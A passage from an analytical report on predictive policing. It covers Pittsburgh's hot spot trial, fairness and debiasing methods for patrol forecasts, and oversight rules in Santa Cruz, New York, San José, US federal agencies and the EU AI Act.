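According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Pittsburgh Crime Hot Spot Project*, the model used reports of crimes with victims and emergency calls, but no racial, demographic, socioeconomic or personal data. The police told the Pittsburgh Task Force on Public Algorithms, an independent group based at the University of Pittsburgh, that the model also left out anything officers initiate, such as traffic stops and arrests.

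Leaving out drug arrests made sense in Pittsburgh. The task force cites a University of Pittsburgh study that found Black and white people used drugs at similar rates. Yet police in the city arrested Black adults for drug offences at four times the rate of white adults, and Black youths at nearly five times the rate of white youths.

Leaving out such records could make the forecast less accurate, since drug markets may help to predict shootings, but weakening the feedback loop is probably worth some loss. The forecast still depends on callers, whose prejudices may affect whom they find suspicious.

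It is not entirely clear whether the model kept to these limits. The task force describes the data as all 206,150 crime incidents that the police reported between 2011 and 2016, plus about a million emergency calls. "All" would normally include drug possession and other offences without a victim. The researchers may have collected everything and then discarded part of it, but an outside reviewer would want to see the working model's list of inputs.

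### Chronic and temporary hot spots

The programme treated two kinds of hot spot separately. *Chronic* hot spots are places where serious crime is likely all year round, and the researchers found them by counting serious crimes in previous years. *Temporary* hot spots have occasional flare-ups. The researchers found these by using a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to predict where violence was likely in the following week.

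Each police zone received six hot spots, three of each kind. Officers patrolled them on foot or by car between calls, so the programme needed no extra staff. They were supposed to use a community policing approach. The laptops in their cars had maps of recent crime.

Pittsburgh used temporary hot spots partly to avoid over-policing. PredPol's boxes in Los Angeles mostly stayed in the same places from week to week, but half of Pittsburgh's hot spots could change every week, and the researchers found that this spread patrols over more of the city. The changing list also pointed commanders to places they might not have known about, whereas officers in Shreveport had complained that their maps showed them nothing new.

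The fixed number of hot spots per zone also limited how far patrols could concentrate in one part of the city. The drawback was that a quiet zone had to have six hot spots too, even if fewer places there needed patrols.

### Effects on violence, arrests and nearby streets

The researchers compared hot spots that got extra patrols with control hot spots that did not. Serious violent crime (murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault) was 25.3% lower per patrolled hot spot. Carnegie Mellon University puts the fall at 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. Route Fifty's *One City Rejected a Policing Algorithm* (2020) gives the 34% figure for hot spots in general, which overstates the fall.

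Patrols reduced crime by a larger percentage in the temporary hot spots, but they prevented more crimes in the chronic ones because more crime happened there to begin with. For example, if the chronic hot spots would have had 100 serious violent crimes without extra patrols and the temporary ones 40, falls of 24% and 34% would prevent 24 crimes and about 14, respectively. A department that moves patrols from chronic to temporary hot spots to share the burden more widely may therefore prevent less violence.

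Finding the chronic hot spots took only a count of past crimes, which any analyst could do, so most of the benefit came from ordinary hot spot policing. The neural network added less.

The researchers found no evidence that crime had moved elsewhere, and weak evidence that neighbouring areas benefited slightly. The number of Black and other non-white victims of serious violence fell by 39.7%. This suggests that the extra patrols also helped the residents whom critics expect them to burden.

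Only foot patrols produced a statistically significant fall in crime. The places where officers chose to walk may have differed from those where they drove, so this does not prove that foot patrols work better than car patrols. But it suggests that a department that copies the forecasts but sends only cars should not expect the same results.

Officers made four arrests in 20,000 hot spot patrols. The researchers found no sign that the patrols had led to excessive arrests of minority residents. This is much better than a programme that leads to mass arrests in an area, but the arrest count doesn't show how many people officers stopped, questioned or searched and then let go.

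All these results come from the team that built the programme, and the task force knew of no external review. The results are more encouraging than those of the earlier field trials, but another city would need to repeat the experiment with independent evaluators before anyone could rely on the reported fall of a quarter.

### Why the programme ended

The university ended the project in December 2019, as the funding ran out, and stopped sharing data with the police. In June 2020, during the nationwide protests over police violence, the task force asked the city to keep the programme suspended. Mayor Bill Peduto replied that he shared its concern that predictive policing could worsen racial inequity, and the city confirmed it had no plans to restart the programme. Pittsburgh City Paper (2020) reported that the city had suspended the programme that June over concerns about racial bias, but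 the programme had already been inactive for six months.

Some members of the task force found the early results compelling and thought the system was probably better than the human judgement it supplemented, while others had significant concerns about the data. The task force did not conclude that the forecasts were biased, but its members all agreed that the lack of transparency and public accountability justified the suspension. They found no effort to consult residents about the design or to tell them about the system before it went into use.

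The county's human services department had shown that more openness was possible. In 2016 it introduced a tool that scores calls about possible child maltreatment to help staff decide which to investigate. It held public meetings, commissioned an outside ethical review and two evaluations, and published its methods. One evaluation found that the tool had narrowed the gap between the rates at which the department opened cases on Black and white children. The department still faced heavy criticism, as Route Fifty notes, but its critics had specific information to examine.

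Peduto suggested that some hot spots might need a social worker or an outreach team more than police. This would change how the city used the forecast but not the data behind it, and a mistaken prediction would do less harm. When Route Fifty asked in July 2020 whether the city had made any progress on the idea, the mayor's office did not respond.

In September 2020 the city council voted to require its approval before any city agency acquires or uses predictive policing technology. PublicSource, a local newsroom, reports that the public safety director can authorise it without approval for up to 90 days to deal with an imminent threat of death, injury or serious property damage. A routine forecast of hot spots would be unlikely to qualify. The bill's sponsor, Corey O'Connor, told Pittsburgh City Paper that if the technology was accurate in five years, the police could make their case to the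 council. The task force had complained about secrecy, which accuracy alone would not resolve.

### How an accurate forecast can still lead to unequal patrols

Pittsburgh's safeguards covered both the data and how police used the forecast. The safeguards on use matter because a department can create inequality even with perfectly accurate data.

Suppose two areas, A and B, have equal populations. A has 60 burglaries and B has 40, every victim reports the crime, and the forecast is exactly right. The department has ten hours of extra patrol to divide between the two areas.

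| Rule | Hours in A | Hours in B | Minutes per burglary in A | Minutes per burglary in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal patrol | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Patrol in proportion to burglaries | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Everyone to the top area | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under the last rule, A gets all the extra police, along with any stops they make, because it has 60% of the burglaries and B has 40%. The result would be the same if A had 51 burglaries and B had 49. Nothing in the data or the forecast is wrong, so no correction to either would help.

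Many departments use a version of this rule without intending to favour one area. Suppose each area has 100 boxes and every box in A is slightly riskier than every box in B. A department that patrols the 20 highest-ranked boxes will send all its officers to A. Risk varies more among real boxes, so the effect is usually weaker, but the ranking still turns small differences in risk into large differences in patrol.

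Concentrating patrols prevents the most crime, as its defenders usually argue, if every hour of patrol is equally effective. For example, if each hour prevents 1% of the burglaries in the area patrolled, the top-area rule prevents 6 burglaries, the proportional rule 5.2 and equal patrol 5. But the sixth hour in the same place probably achieves less than the first. If each hour after the fifth is only half as effective, the ranking reverses, with equal patrol preventing 5 burglaries, the proportional rule 4.9 and the top-area rule 4.5.

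A department therefore needs to know how quickly the benefit of patrol declines before it can claim that preventing crime requires unequal patrols.

### Mohler and colleagues' fairness penalty

A more technical approach is to change the forecast so that it marks fewer boxes where one racial group lives. Mohler, Raje and colleagues tried this in their 2018 paper, *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*, using a version of the aftershock formula behind PredPol, the company that two of the five authors had co-founded.

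They first measured how much patrol each racial group would receive, assuming that every marked box gets the same amount:

*p* = average number of the group's residents living in marked boxes each day / number of the group's residents in the city.

They then took the difference in *p* between each pair of groups, squared it and added up the results to get *F*, which is zero when all groups receive equal patrol per person. A forecasting program normally chooses the settings that best fit past crime. Mohler and colleagues instead had it choose the settings that gave the highest value of

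(fit to past crime) − *χF*,

where *χ* is a number that sets how much weight equality gets. At zero, there is no penalty for unequal patrols and the program simply fits the crime records, though it still uses each area's racial make-up to estimate the background rate. The higher the number, the more accuracy the program gives up for equal patrols.

For example, suppose a city has 10,000 Black and 20,000 white residents, and the marked boxes contain the homes of 300 people from each group. Then *p* is 3% for Black residents and 1.5% for white residents, so *F* is 0.015², or 0.000225. If the program moves some boxes so that the marked boxes together contain the homes of 200 Black and 400 white residents, both values become 2% and the penalty falls to zero.

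The program needs data on the racial make-up of each area to do this. A model that excludes race, as PredPol's did, cannot measure whether its patrols fall unequally among racial groups.

Mohler and colleagues fitted the model to 2012 crime records from Indianapolis and tested it on 2013. Each day the model marked 50 boxes, 300 metres on a side, for each of four crimes: aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Without the penalty, Hispanic residents would have received 2 to 4 times as much patrol per person as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. With the penalty, patrol levels were nearly equal for robbery and car theft, but for assault and burglary they remained 20–35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents.

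The penalty made the forecasts much less accurate. The researchers scored each model by dividing the share of crime that fell in its marked boxes by the share of the city's area those boxes covered, so random boxes would score 1. The ordinary model scored 30% to 250% higher than the model with the penalty, depending on the crime.

Even so, the fairer model scored between 6 and just over 15. Mohler and colleagues point out that this may be better than human analysts, who scored below 3 in the Los Angeles trial. That comparison is weak because the score depends on how concentrated crime is and how much of the city the boxes cover, and both differed between the two cities.

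The penalty works the same way whether high crime figures reflect biased records or real crime. Moving patrols away from Black neighbourhoods corrects an error if the figures are high because police make unjustified arrests there, but it takes protection away from victims if they are high because more residents are robbed. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the choice to people who know the city and its data. Equal averages can also hide heavy patrols on a few blocks, and the penalty does not stop an officer from searching Black residents more often than white residents in the same box.

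PredPol's chief executive told The Markup that the company had not adopted the method because of this danger to victims. The argument is serious in the case of robbery and burglary, and the fall in non-white victims in Pittsburgh gives it some support. It is weaker where victims in different areas report crime at different rates, and it does not justify the company making the choice for its customers. PredPol did not send the study to the police departments that used its software, saying that the study "was an academic study conducted independently of PredPol". A city council might have accepted the method's small penalty if it had known about the option.

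Departments can also leave the forecast unchanged and limit inequality when they assign patrols, using a method the criminologist Andrew Wheeler (2018) proposed in *New preprint*. Full equality again greatly reduced the number of crimes the patrols covered, from 30 to 17 in his hypothetical example. He thought a department could realistically promise only that its forecasts would not worsen existing racial disparities in police contact. An advantage of this approach is that commanders can still see where the model predicts crime and what they give up by sending officers elsewhere.

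### A debiasing method for patrol management

A newer approach removes inputs that are closely associated with race. Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues (2024) tested it in *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* on ResourceRouter, the product that PredPol's former customers moved to. Two of the five authors worked for SoundThinking, which sells ResourceRouter.

ResourceRouter uses about 150 inputs, including past crime, weather, the time of day and the locations of certain businesses. Many of them have some connection with race because American cities are segregated. The aim was to stop such inputs from driving the forecast while keeping it accurate. The method works as follows:

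1. Train the model on all the inputs and measure each one's *gain*, which is how much it contributes to the predictions.
2. Measure how closely each input tracks the racial make-up of an area, and make a first cut of those with a correlation above 0.5.
3. Combine gain and correlation into a score for each remaining input, and remove any input whose score is above a chosen limit.
4. Retrain the model and repeat the previous step until no input exceeds the limit, accuracy falls by more than 10%, or five rounds have passed.

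With *g* for gain and *c* for correlation, the score is

[ln(2 + 10*gc* + 20*gc*³) − 0.69] / 2.

An input with a gain of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.4 scores about 0.12. The researchers used limits of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.3, and the method would remove this input only at 0.05. They varied the limit to reflect the costs of different crimes, so the developer still decides how much racial association to tolerate.

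Einarsson and colleagues trained models for four unnamed police agencies and tested them on six months of later data. They measured accuracy as the probability that the model would rank a place and shift with a crime above one without. Random guessing would score 0.5. In one city, the score for burglary fell from 0.842 to 0.836 after five rounds of removing inputs that tracked the Hispanic share of residents. In another, the score for violent crime went from 0.869 to 0.870 after five rounds based on the Black share. The inputs that most often tracked race were poverty, the share of homes that were rented, and household income.

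This seems to reduce accuracy far less than the fairness penalty does, but the two accuracy measures are not comparable. ResourceRouter's measure covers every place and shift, most of which have no crime. A department patrols only the few places at the top of the ranking, and the model could become less accurate there with little effect on the overall score.

Before the test, the researchers also added census inputs and entered some of the existing ones in two forms, so that the method would have more to remove. Removing an input loses little if another contains nearly the same information.

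That overlap is also the method's main weakness. If poverty and emergency calls both point to the same ten blocks, removing poverty as an input may lead the model to rely more on the calls and mark the same blocks as before. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain why accuracy held up. They left strictly equal patrols to future work, so their results show that they removed inputs associated with race, but not that Black or Hispanic residents would receive a smaller share of patrols.

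They also argue that it would be wrong to remove reliable crime data just because the data correlate with race. PredPol's argument is similar and has the same problem, since someone must first establish that the crime data are reliable. Their model used emergency calls as a measure of crime, and they concede that trust in the police affects who calls.

A department that wants more equal patrols should therefore measure where officers go before and after any such correction, because removing inputs is not evidence that patrols changed.

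### What to monitor after launch, and when to stop

Commercial products already keep some of the necessary records. According to Einarsson and colleagues, ResourceRouter shows officers a 15-minute timer in each patrol area, counts their visits, and blocks an area for a set time after a visit so that they have to go elsewhere first. It also logs where officers went, how long they stayed and what tactics they used. The timer is based on research from 1995, which found that visits of 10 to 15 minutes were the most effective and that their benefit could last for hours. If that holds, limiting the time officers spend in one place reduces prevention only slightly and spares residents a constant police presence.

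A department should check these logs against another source, such as vehicle location data, because the Los Angeles police counted parked cars as patrols. It also needs the stop and search records that an outside auditor would ask for, because stops can do harm even without an arrest. The Markup cites a 2019 study in which intensive hot spot policing in New York lowered the school performance of Black boys in the targeted neighbourhoods. In another study, boys whom police stopped more often were more likely to report delinquent behaviour up to 18 months later, although this association alone does not prove that the stops caused it.

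To know whether the patrols still prevent crime, the department has to keep a comparison group. Each week it could list slightly more hot spots than it can cover and choose by lottery which ones get extra patrol. Officers would still answer calls in the others. Without a comparison group, a citywide rise or fall in crime would look like an effect of the programme.

The department should write its stopping rules before launch, before anyone has a reputation to defend. Harm to residents should trigger a pause quickly. Pittsburgh's figure was one arrest per 5,000 patrols. If that is the true rate, five or more arrests in the next 5,000 patrols would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Five arrests would therefore be a good reason to pause and find out whether officers had changed their tactics, even if every arrest was lawful. The department could set similar limits for stops per hour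 of patrol, racial gaps in searches that find nothing, and complaints.

A lack of benefit takes longer to establish. The Philadelphia trial showed that three months in a few boxes is not enough to detect even a large effect, so a department might need a year or more of comparisons. It can set an end date for the programme, after which the forecasts stop unless the results justify renewing them. Without an end date, a programme with no measurable effect can continue indefinitely because nobody has proved that it fails.

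Any change to the crimes, inputs or number of boxes should restart the review, since the old results may no longer apply. The task force recommends involving the public from the earliest plans through any later substantive change. It also recommends using outside reviewers for high-risk systems, in which it includes predictive policing.

Someone also needs the authority to stop the programme. The task force cites research suggesting that people with less power are less willing to disregard an algorithm's output, so a department cannot count on patrol officers to object. A named senior official should make the decision, and the oversight body should be able to order a stop if that official does not act. Any stop has to cover forecasts already in circulation as well as new ones. In Pittsburgh, the forecasts depended on a weekly update, so they became useless soon after the data stopped. But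 in Chicago, officers could still see people's risk scores more than two years after the department had last recalculated them.

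## Santa Cruz, New York and San José: bans and disclosure rules in the United States

The city council in Santa Cruz, California, voted to ban predictive policing three months before Pittsburgh's council claimed a say over it. Santa Cruz was the first American city to ban it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020). New York and San José require disclosure instead, though from different people.

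### From PredPol's home town to a ban

Santa Cruz police began experimenting with predictive policing in 2011, and PredPol's founders set up the company in the city a year later. On 23 June 2020, the city voted unanimously to ban predictive policing and facial recognition. Government Technology's *Santa Cruz, Calif., Bans Predictive Policing Technology* reports that the police chief, Andy Mills, supported the ban and said his officers had stopped using the software in 2017. The ban therefore did not end an active programme, and mainly limits what future police chiefs can buy.

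Mayor Justin Cummings argued that racial bias in policing biases the data and therefore the forecasts. In Good Times' *Was It Racist?*, he said police data needed much work before departments could use it to plan patrols. His argument is stronger against forecasts based on drug arrests than against those based on victims' reports, though the latter also had errors in the Bogotá simulation.

EFF makes a broader case for bans that depends less on the data. It argues that technology is no substitute for community engagement, and that algorithms should not determine which neighbourhoods get the most policing. But under a ban on software, a commander with a hot spot map would still have to decide that, often from the same records.

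The City of Santa Cruz's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) defines predictive policing technology as software "used to predict information or trends about crime or criminality", whether past or future. It covers forecasts of where crime will happen, who will commit it and whom it will affect. City departments may not obtain, keep, access or use such software unless the council first passes a resolution finding that it

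- "meets scientifically validated and peer reviewed research"
- safeguards the civil rights and liberties of all people
- will not perpetuate bias.

PredPol said that its product met these conditions, while a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union called the ban "ironclad". The wording could allow a sympathetic council to approve PredPol or a sceptical one to refuse every product. The first condition does not specify what the research has to show, so PredPol could point to its peer-reviewed trial in Los Angeles, although that trial did not show that the software reduced crime by more than analysts did. Hardly any tool could meet the third condition, because nobody can guarantee that a forecast based on police records will never perpetuate bias.

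The ordinance makes an exception for forecasts that city staff receive without asking. Staff may use such a forecast if they log it and publish the log on the council's website within 30 days or in the agenda for its next regular meeting. If the Border Patrol sent Santa Cruz police an unrequested tip about a driver, an officer could act on it, but the public would later learn of it. Drivers stopped after such tips in Texas and Montana had no similar protection. The ordinance does not bind the county sheriff or federal agents working in the city.

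Any resident, or anyone else harmed by a violation, can ask a court to stop it and order the deletion of unlawfully collected information. They must first give the city written notice and 90 days to correct the problem. The city must post a public notice describing any correction it makes. The ordinance provides for no fines or damages, so a department that broke the rules for a few weeks and then stopped would face few consequences.

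### What a ban covers when prediction is one feature

The definition depends on what software does, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by renaming its product. The ban is harder to apply to a large data platform that includes a forecasting feature. If officers use the feature, the ban clearly applies. If the department buys the platform for its records search and never opens the feature, it could argue that it does not have software "used to predict" crime. A resident could reply that the city has still obtained predictive software.

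A ban would probably allow the cheapest service from Geolitica, as PredPol was later called, which left the choice of patrol areas to the department, but forbid the one with automatic patrol guidance. The council would therefore need to know which service the police had bought, but the ordinance does not require a list of the software's features or of which ones are switched on.

According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2020), a group that campaigns for limits on federal power, a council committee approved an earlier draft in March that would also have required a written policy, public debate and council approval for any surveillance technology. That draft might have helped, because the council would have examined each platform before the police bought it. The City of Oakland (2021) combined the two approaches by adding a prohibition on predictive policing to its 2018 surveillance ordinance,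 which already provided for review by a privacy commission and the council.

The Santa Cruz definition may also cover too much. Its reference to crime "in the past" seems to include Patternizr, a program that New York police detectives use in investigations to estimate the probability that a past burglary, robbery or theft belongs to a series of similar crimes. The definition could even include a spreadsheet that projects next month's burglaries from last year's, though an analyst could lawfully make the same estimate on paper. That would be odd, because the spreadsheet is easier to check than the analyst's judgement.

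### The Brennan Center's lawsuit in New York

The public learned about the New York City Police Department's (NYPD) forecasts through a lawsuit. In June 2016 the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, requested records about predictive policing under the state's Freedom of Information Law. The NYPD refused, saying that the records would reveal non-routine investigative techniques. When the Center appealed, the department cited further grounds, including trade secrets and the security of its computer systems. The Center sued that December.

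The department told the court that three vendors had tested their software for it on the understanding that the results would stay secret. One of its officials said that publishing the results could damage the vendors' market position, and the department argued that other companies would then be less willing to demonstrate their products.

In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept* (2017), Judge Barbara Jaffe of New York County Supreme Court rejected the police department's trade secret claim because the official supporting it had shown no particular knowledge of the market and relied on hearsay. She found that a nondisclosure agreement did not prove that disclosure would cause substantial harm, and that the warning about future vendors was "fatally speculative". Any agency that cites trade secrecy could face the same demand for evidence, although a trial court's ruling does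 not bind courts elsewhere.

Jaffe ordered the department to release its emails with the vendors, its forecasts up to six months before the ruling, and notes by Evan Levine, who ran its data analytics. She wanted to read the summary of the vendors' results herself before deciding whether to release it. The Center did not get the crime data used to make the forecasts because it had asked for the data too late in the case. It would have to file a new request. It had already dropped its demand for the algorithm and the code. An outside researcher would therefore have had the forecasts but not the records needed to find out why the program had made them.

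The Brennan Center began receiving documents in November 2018, 29 months after its request. The documents showed that between April and June 2016, PredPol, KeyStats and Azavea, the developer of HunchLab, took part in a comparison. Each had a 45-day trial, according to The Intercept (2018). The department then chose to develop its own algorithm, according to the Brennan Center's account of the records.

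Levine's notes describe an early in-house test. He used complaints of robbery, burglary and grand larceny from 28 days in May 2014 to pick ten boxes of 500 by 500 feet, and checked how much crime fell inside them in the first week of June. He compared the result with the ten boxes that would have captured the most crime, which shows how much a forecast could improve. The department blacked out the algorithm, and a single week is too short to establish that a method works.

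### What New York police have to publish

The New York City Council passed the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act five days before the Santa Cruz vote. The act requires the police to publish an "impact and use policy", a kind of impact assessment, for each surveillance technology. Each policy covers ten subjects, including what the technology can do, the rules for using it, how long the police keep the data, who else can see the data, staff training, internal audits and any potential disparate impact.

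The police must post a draft at least 90 days before using a new technology. The public has 45 days to comment, and the department then has 45 days to publish the final version. The police commissioner must consider the comments but doesn't have to follow them, and no outside body has to approve the technology.

The department posted 36 draft policies in January 2021, on time. It received 7,819 comments, marked 7,392 of them as potential spam, and said the rest were identical messages sent through two advocacy groups' websites. Three police lawyers reviewed the comments. Some commenters pointed out that "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning" had no standard definition, and the department deleted the terms in response. Its draft policy on data analysis tools had stated that the tools used neither technology, but the final version no longer addressed whether they did.

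### What the inspector general found

The act also requires the police department's inspector general, who works within the city's Department of Investigation (DOI), to audit every year whether the police follow their own policies. The first review, in *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the NYPD Issues Report* (2022), found that the police had "largely complied" with the duty to publish. But the inspector general could not carry out the audit, because the policies were too vague to check officers' conduct against. Many used the same wording about how long the police kept data and which agencies could see it.

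The department had also grouped several technologies under one policy, which could let it add a new device to an existing group and start using it without notice. In April 2023 the department announced new technologies as "enhancements" to existing ones, which in its view needed an addendum to an old policy but no 90-day wait, according to City & State (2023). A year later, the inspector general objected that the police had placed Digidog, a remotely operated robot, under the policy for "situational awareness cameras", and called this use of grouping "overly expansive" in a report quoted by City & State (2024).

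The law itself also had a gap, because as first written it required the police to discuss the disparate impact of the *policy* but not of the technology. A policy that says officers must treat everyone equally has no disparate impact on paper, even if the technology sends them mostly to Black neighbourhoods. Only five of the 36 policies addressed the technology's effects.

Seattle's published report on its number plate readers was 353 pages long and named the outside bodies that could see the data. Of the places the inspector general compared, only New York required neither community input nor a vote by lawmakers on the police's choice of technologies.

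Publishing a policy can still help to expose a breach, because it gives investigators a written rule to compare police conduct with. In December 2024 the Department of Investigation found that the police drone programme had violated its own disclosure policy, according to Pozarycki (2024), in *NYPD's eye-in-the-sky drone program violated its own public disclosure policy*.

### The 2025 amendments

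The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 56 of 2025* (2025) tightened the act. It treats two technologies as distinct if they differ in function, and it requires a separate policy and 90 days' notice for each new and distinct technology. The police must name each product and its manufacturer unless this would endanger someone or interfere with an active investigation. They must also name every outside body with access to the data and discuss the disparate impact of the technology itself.

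Police had opposed an earlier draft as ambiguous and burdensome. A department official was concerned that each minor upgrade would require a new policy, according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's concerns and negotiations regarding Intro 480* (2025). The final law exempts routine software updates that do not materially change what a technology can do. This is a reasonable compromise. It should not exempt a vendor's update that adds crime forecasts to a search tool, because forecasting is a different function. However, the police are the first to decide whether an update is exempt, and outsiders may not know about the update.

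The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* (2025) entitles city investigators to a full list of the police department's surveillance technologies on request, with the function of each, and to a list of new and discontinued ones twice a year. The police can withhold a product's name from the public but not from the investigators.

These powers depend on someone using them. The inspector general's post was vacant in May 2026, according to *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight* (Sussman, 2026). The Department of Investigation said it had felt it should wait for a new commissioner to make the appointment.

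### Missing forecasts in New York's disclosures

Even under the stricter law, a New Yorker would struggle to learn whether the police still forecast crime. The NYPD's *Data Analysis Tools* (2026), a policy revised in February to comply with the amendments, does not mention forecasting. It describes the tools as capable only of searching police data, and it names two products but withholds the names of others. The NYPD's reason is that disclosure would interfere with active investigations and help people get around the system. That reason could apply to almost any police software, although the law requires an explanation specific to the technology.

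On disparate impact, the department writes that it "does not believe" the tools affect any protected group unequally, but it gives no figures. Much of its argument relies on the rules for officers, such as the rule that information from a data analysis program alone does not amount to probable cause. That rule limits arrests but does not affect where officers patrol.

A separate city law requires agencies to report algorithmic tools that affect the public, including those that use predictive analytics. For 2025, the police listed facial recognition, Patternizr and ShotSpotter's gunshot detection, but no crime forecasting tools, according to the New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026).

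The department may have stopped forecasting crime, or it may have decided that its forecasts do not meet the definition. Or it may cover them in another policy, such as the one for its Domain Awareness System, the data platform that the Brennan Center said contained the algorithm. Neither document gives an explanation.

The city's child welfare agency disclosed far more about a prediction that is at least as sensitive. Its entry in the same report describes a model that ranks open investigations by a child's risk of severe harm over the next two years. The agency lists the source, dates and size of the training data, and says it uses the ranking only to choose cases for an extra quality review. The staff who investigate or review a case do not see the score. A police department could publish the same facts about a burglary forecast without revealing which locations it predicts for the next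 day.

### San José's questions for vendors

City departments in San José, California, must assess the risks of an AI system before they start using it. The city's principles also require AI tools to be effective, transparent to the public and equitable in their effects. In *Predictive policing AI is on the rise*, Lungu presents this as a better model for police technology than the secrecy common in other cities.

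San José asks vendors to fill in a standard fact sheet covering their system's purpose, training and test data, measured performance, known bias, and the conditions in which it works badly. The city also publishes a register of AI systems it has reviewed. Buyers have leverage to ask for this information because a vendor that refuses can lose the sale. New York's police had to defend the secrecy of their vendors' test results in court after trials of the software had ended. A city that requires such results before buying can make publishing them a condition of the purchase.

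Lungu, a researcher at the University of Virginia, thinks such measures could make it much harder for companies to withhold information as trade secrets. That is too optimistic if the city relies on the vendor's answers. PredPol's drug predictions in Piscataway depended on settings the police department chose, so a fact sheet completed before the sale could not have revealed those settings. The city would need to see them afterwards and test the forecasts on its own crime records.

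Lungu gives no example of San José applying its rules to a predictive policing tool. The process may work well for translation software but fail with a crime forecast, where the police may ask for secrecy too and the people most affected are not the users.

### Federal rules and advice to police

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-25-21, which sets rules for AI use by executive agencies such as the Department of Homeland Security. It does not bind city police or county sheriffs. The memorandum treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and write an impact assessment before using it. The agency must then monitor the system, train its operators, maintain human oversight and offer a way to appeal. Agencies had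 a year to comply, and were supposed to stop using any system that still fell short after that.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The second ground is broad, and the agency that wants to use the system decides whether it applies. The agency must report each waiver to the budget office and publish a summary. The memorandum also excludes national security systems and exempts limited pilots that meet certain conditions.

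The definition could exclude the Border Patrol's algorithm for detecting unusual journeys. A tip from the algorithm can lead to a roadside stop and a search, which affect the driver's rights. But the agency could argue that the principal basis for the stop was the traffic offence the local officer found, or the judgement of the agent who reviewed the result. If that argument succeeded, hiding a prediction behind a traffic offence would also weaken the rules on testing it.

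Professional guidance is not binding, but it can influence what police chiefs ask vendors. *Predictive Use of Artificial Intelligence in Policing*, a 2026 primer for police agencies, says there is "limited" evidence that existing tools are accurate and effective. It adds that independent researchers have not tested many of the vendors' claims, and that proprietary software makes such testing harder. It advises agencies to check predictions against other information, audit the data, and give residents a chance to comment.

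This advice is sound and matches the results of the field trials. The primer also recommends using several years of data where practicable, because more data generally improve predictions. That advice is less careful, since a longer history can also preserve records from a period of unlawful policing. The primer's examples of predictive technology include PredPol, which had closed by then, and HunchLab, which its developer had sold eight years earlier.

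### Five questions about each set of rules

| Question | Santa Cruz | New York | San José | Federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose? | City departments | The police | Vendors and city departments | The agency using the AI |
| When? | Before obtaining the software; soon after using an unrequested forecast | 90 days before using a distinct technology | Before the city uses the system | Before high-impact use for the assessment; after any waiver |
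| To whom? | The council; the public for unrequested forecasts | The public, mayor and council speaker; city investigators see more | City reviewers, with a public register | The budget office and the public for waivers |
| Who can refuse approval? | The city council | Nobody outside the department | The city, as the buyer | The agency's own officials |
| What follows a breach? | A lawsuit, if the city does not correct it within 90 days | A critical report; the act sets no penalty | A matter for the city and its contract with the vendor | The agency is supposed to stop using the system |

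Santa Cruz has the strongest controls because elected officials can refuse the software and residents can go to court. New York requires far more detailed disclosure, but the police can publish a policy, receive thousands of objections and still proceed. *A look at how the NYPD built its surveillance system* (Aronczyk, November 2026) reported that the city's police had adopted surveillance systems without the public oversight that cities usually require.

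A combination would work better than either. The council could approve each use of a forecast for a fixed period, after reading a disclosure as detailed as the child welfare agency's. Residents could sue if the police went beyond what the council had approved, and the police would have to report results before the council renewed its approval. Neither Santa Cruz's ordinance nor New York's act requires the police to publish whether forecasts reduced crime, or how many people officers stopped in the marked areas.

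Santa Cruz's ban also applies equally to software that maps where burglaries are likely and software that lists people likely to commit them. The evidence from Chicago and Pasco County suggests that the lists should have stricter rules, because they can lead police to visit the same person repeatedly for months.

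## The European Union's ban on predicting individual crime from profiling alone

The European Union's ban, unlike Santa Cruz's, distinguishes between burglary maps and lists of likely offenders. The EU's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Act forbids some predictions about individuals and leaves most place-based prediction alone. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025 and applies to police forces that use a prohibited system and companies that sell one.

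Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act forbids using an AI system to assess or predict "the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence" if the assessment is based "solely" on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. It exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime. The ban applies only if a system meets every condition, which creates a "high threshold", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

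### The ban phrase by phrase

Most of what follows relies on the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the article means.

The ban applies only to AI systems. Under the act, these include models that learn from data how much each factor should count, but not software that only applies rules written by people. The ban would probably not have covered the points that Los Angeles analysts added up for Operation LASER, even though a learned score could have sent officers after the same people.

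The ban covers predictions of a person's risk of committing a criminal offence at any stage, from crime prevention to bail and probation. It does not cover estimates of who will become a victim, such as a domestic violence assessment. Calling Chicago's combined score a victim list should not have exempted it, since it also estimated the risk of offending. The ban does not cover predictions of administrative offences, such as minor traffic violations. A government cannot avoid the ban just by reclassifying a crime as an administrative offence, because the Court of Justice also considers the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty.

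The ban applies only to predictions about a "natural person", meaning a human being, so police may still score companies for fraud risk. Police may not avoid the ban by building a profile of a group, such as "gangsters", and applying it to an individual, because that counts as profiling the individual.

The ban covers predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits. Recital 42, part of the act's preamble, gives nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such traits. The word "solely" matters most, because an assessment that also relies on something else may be legal. The European Commission tries to prevent easy evasion by requiring the other elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful".

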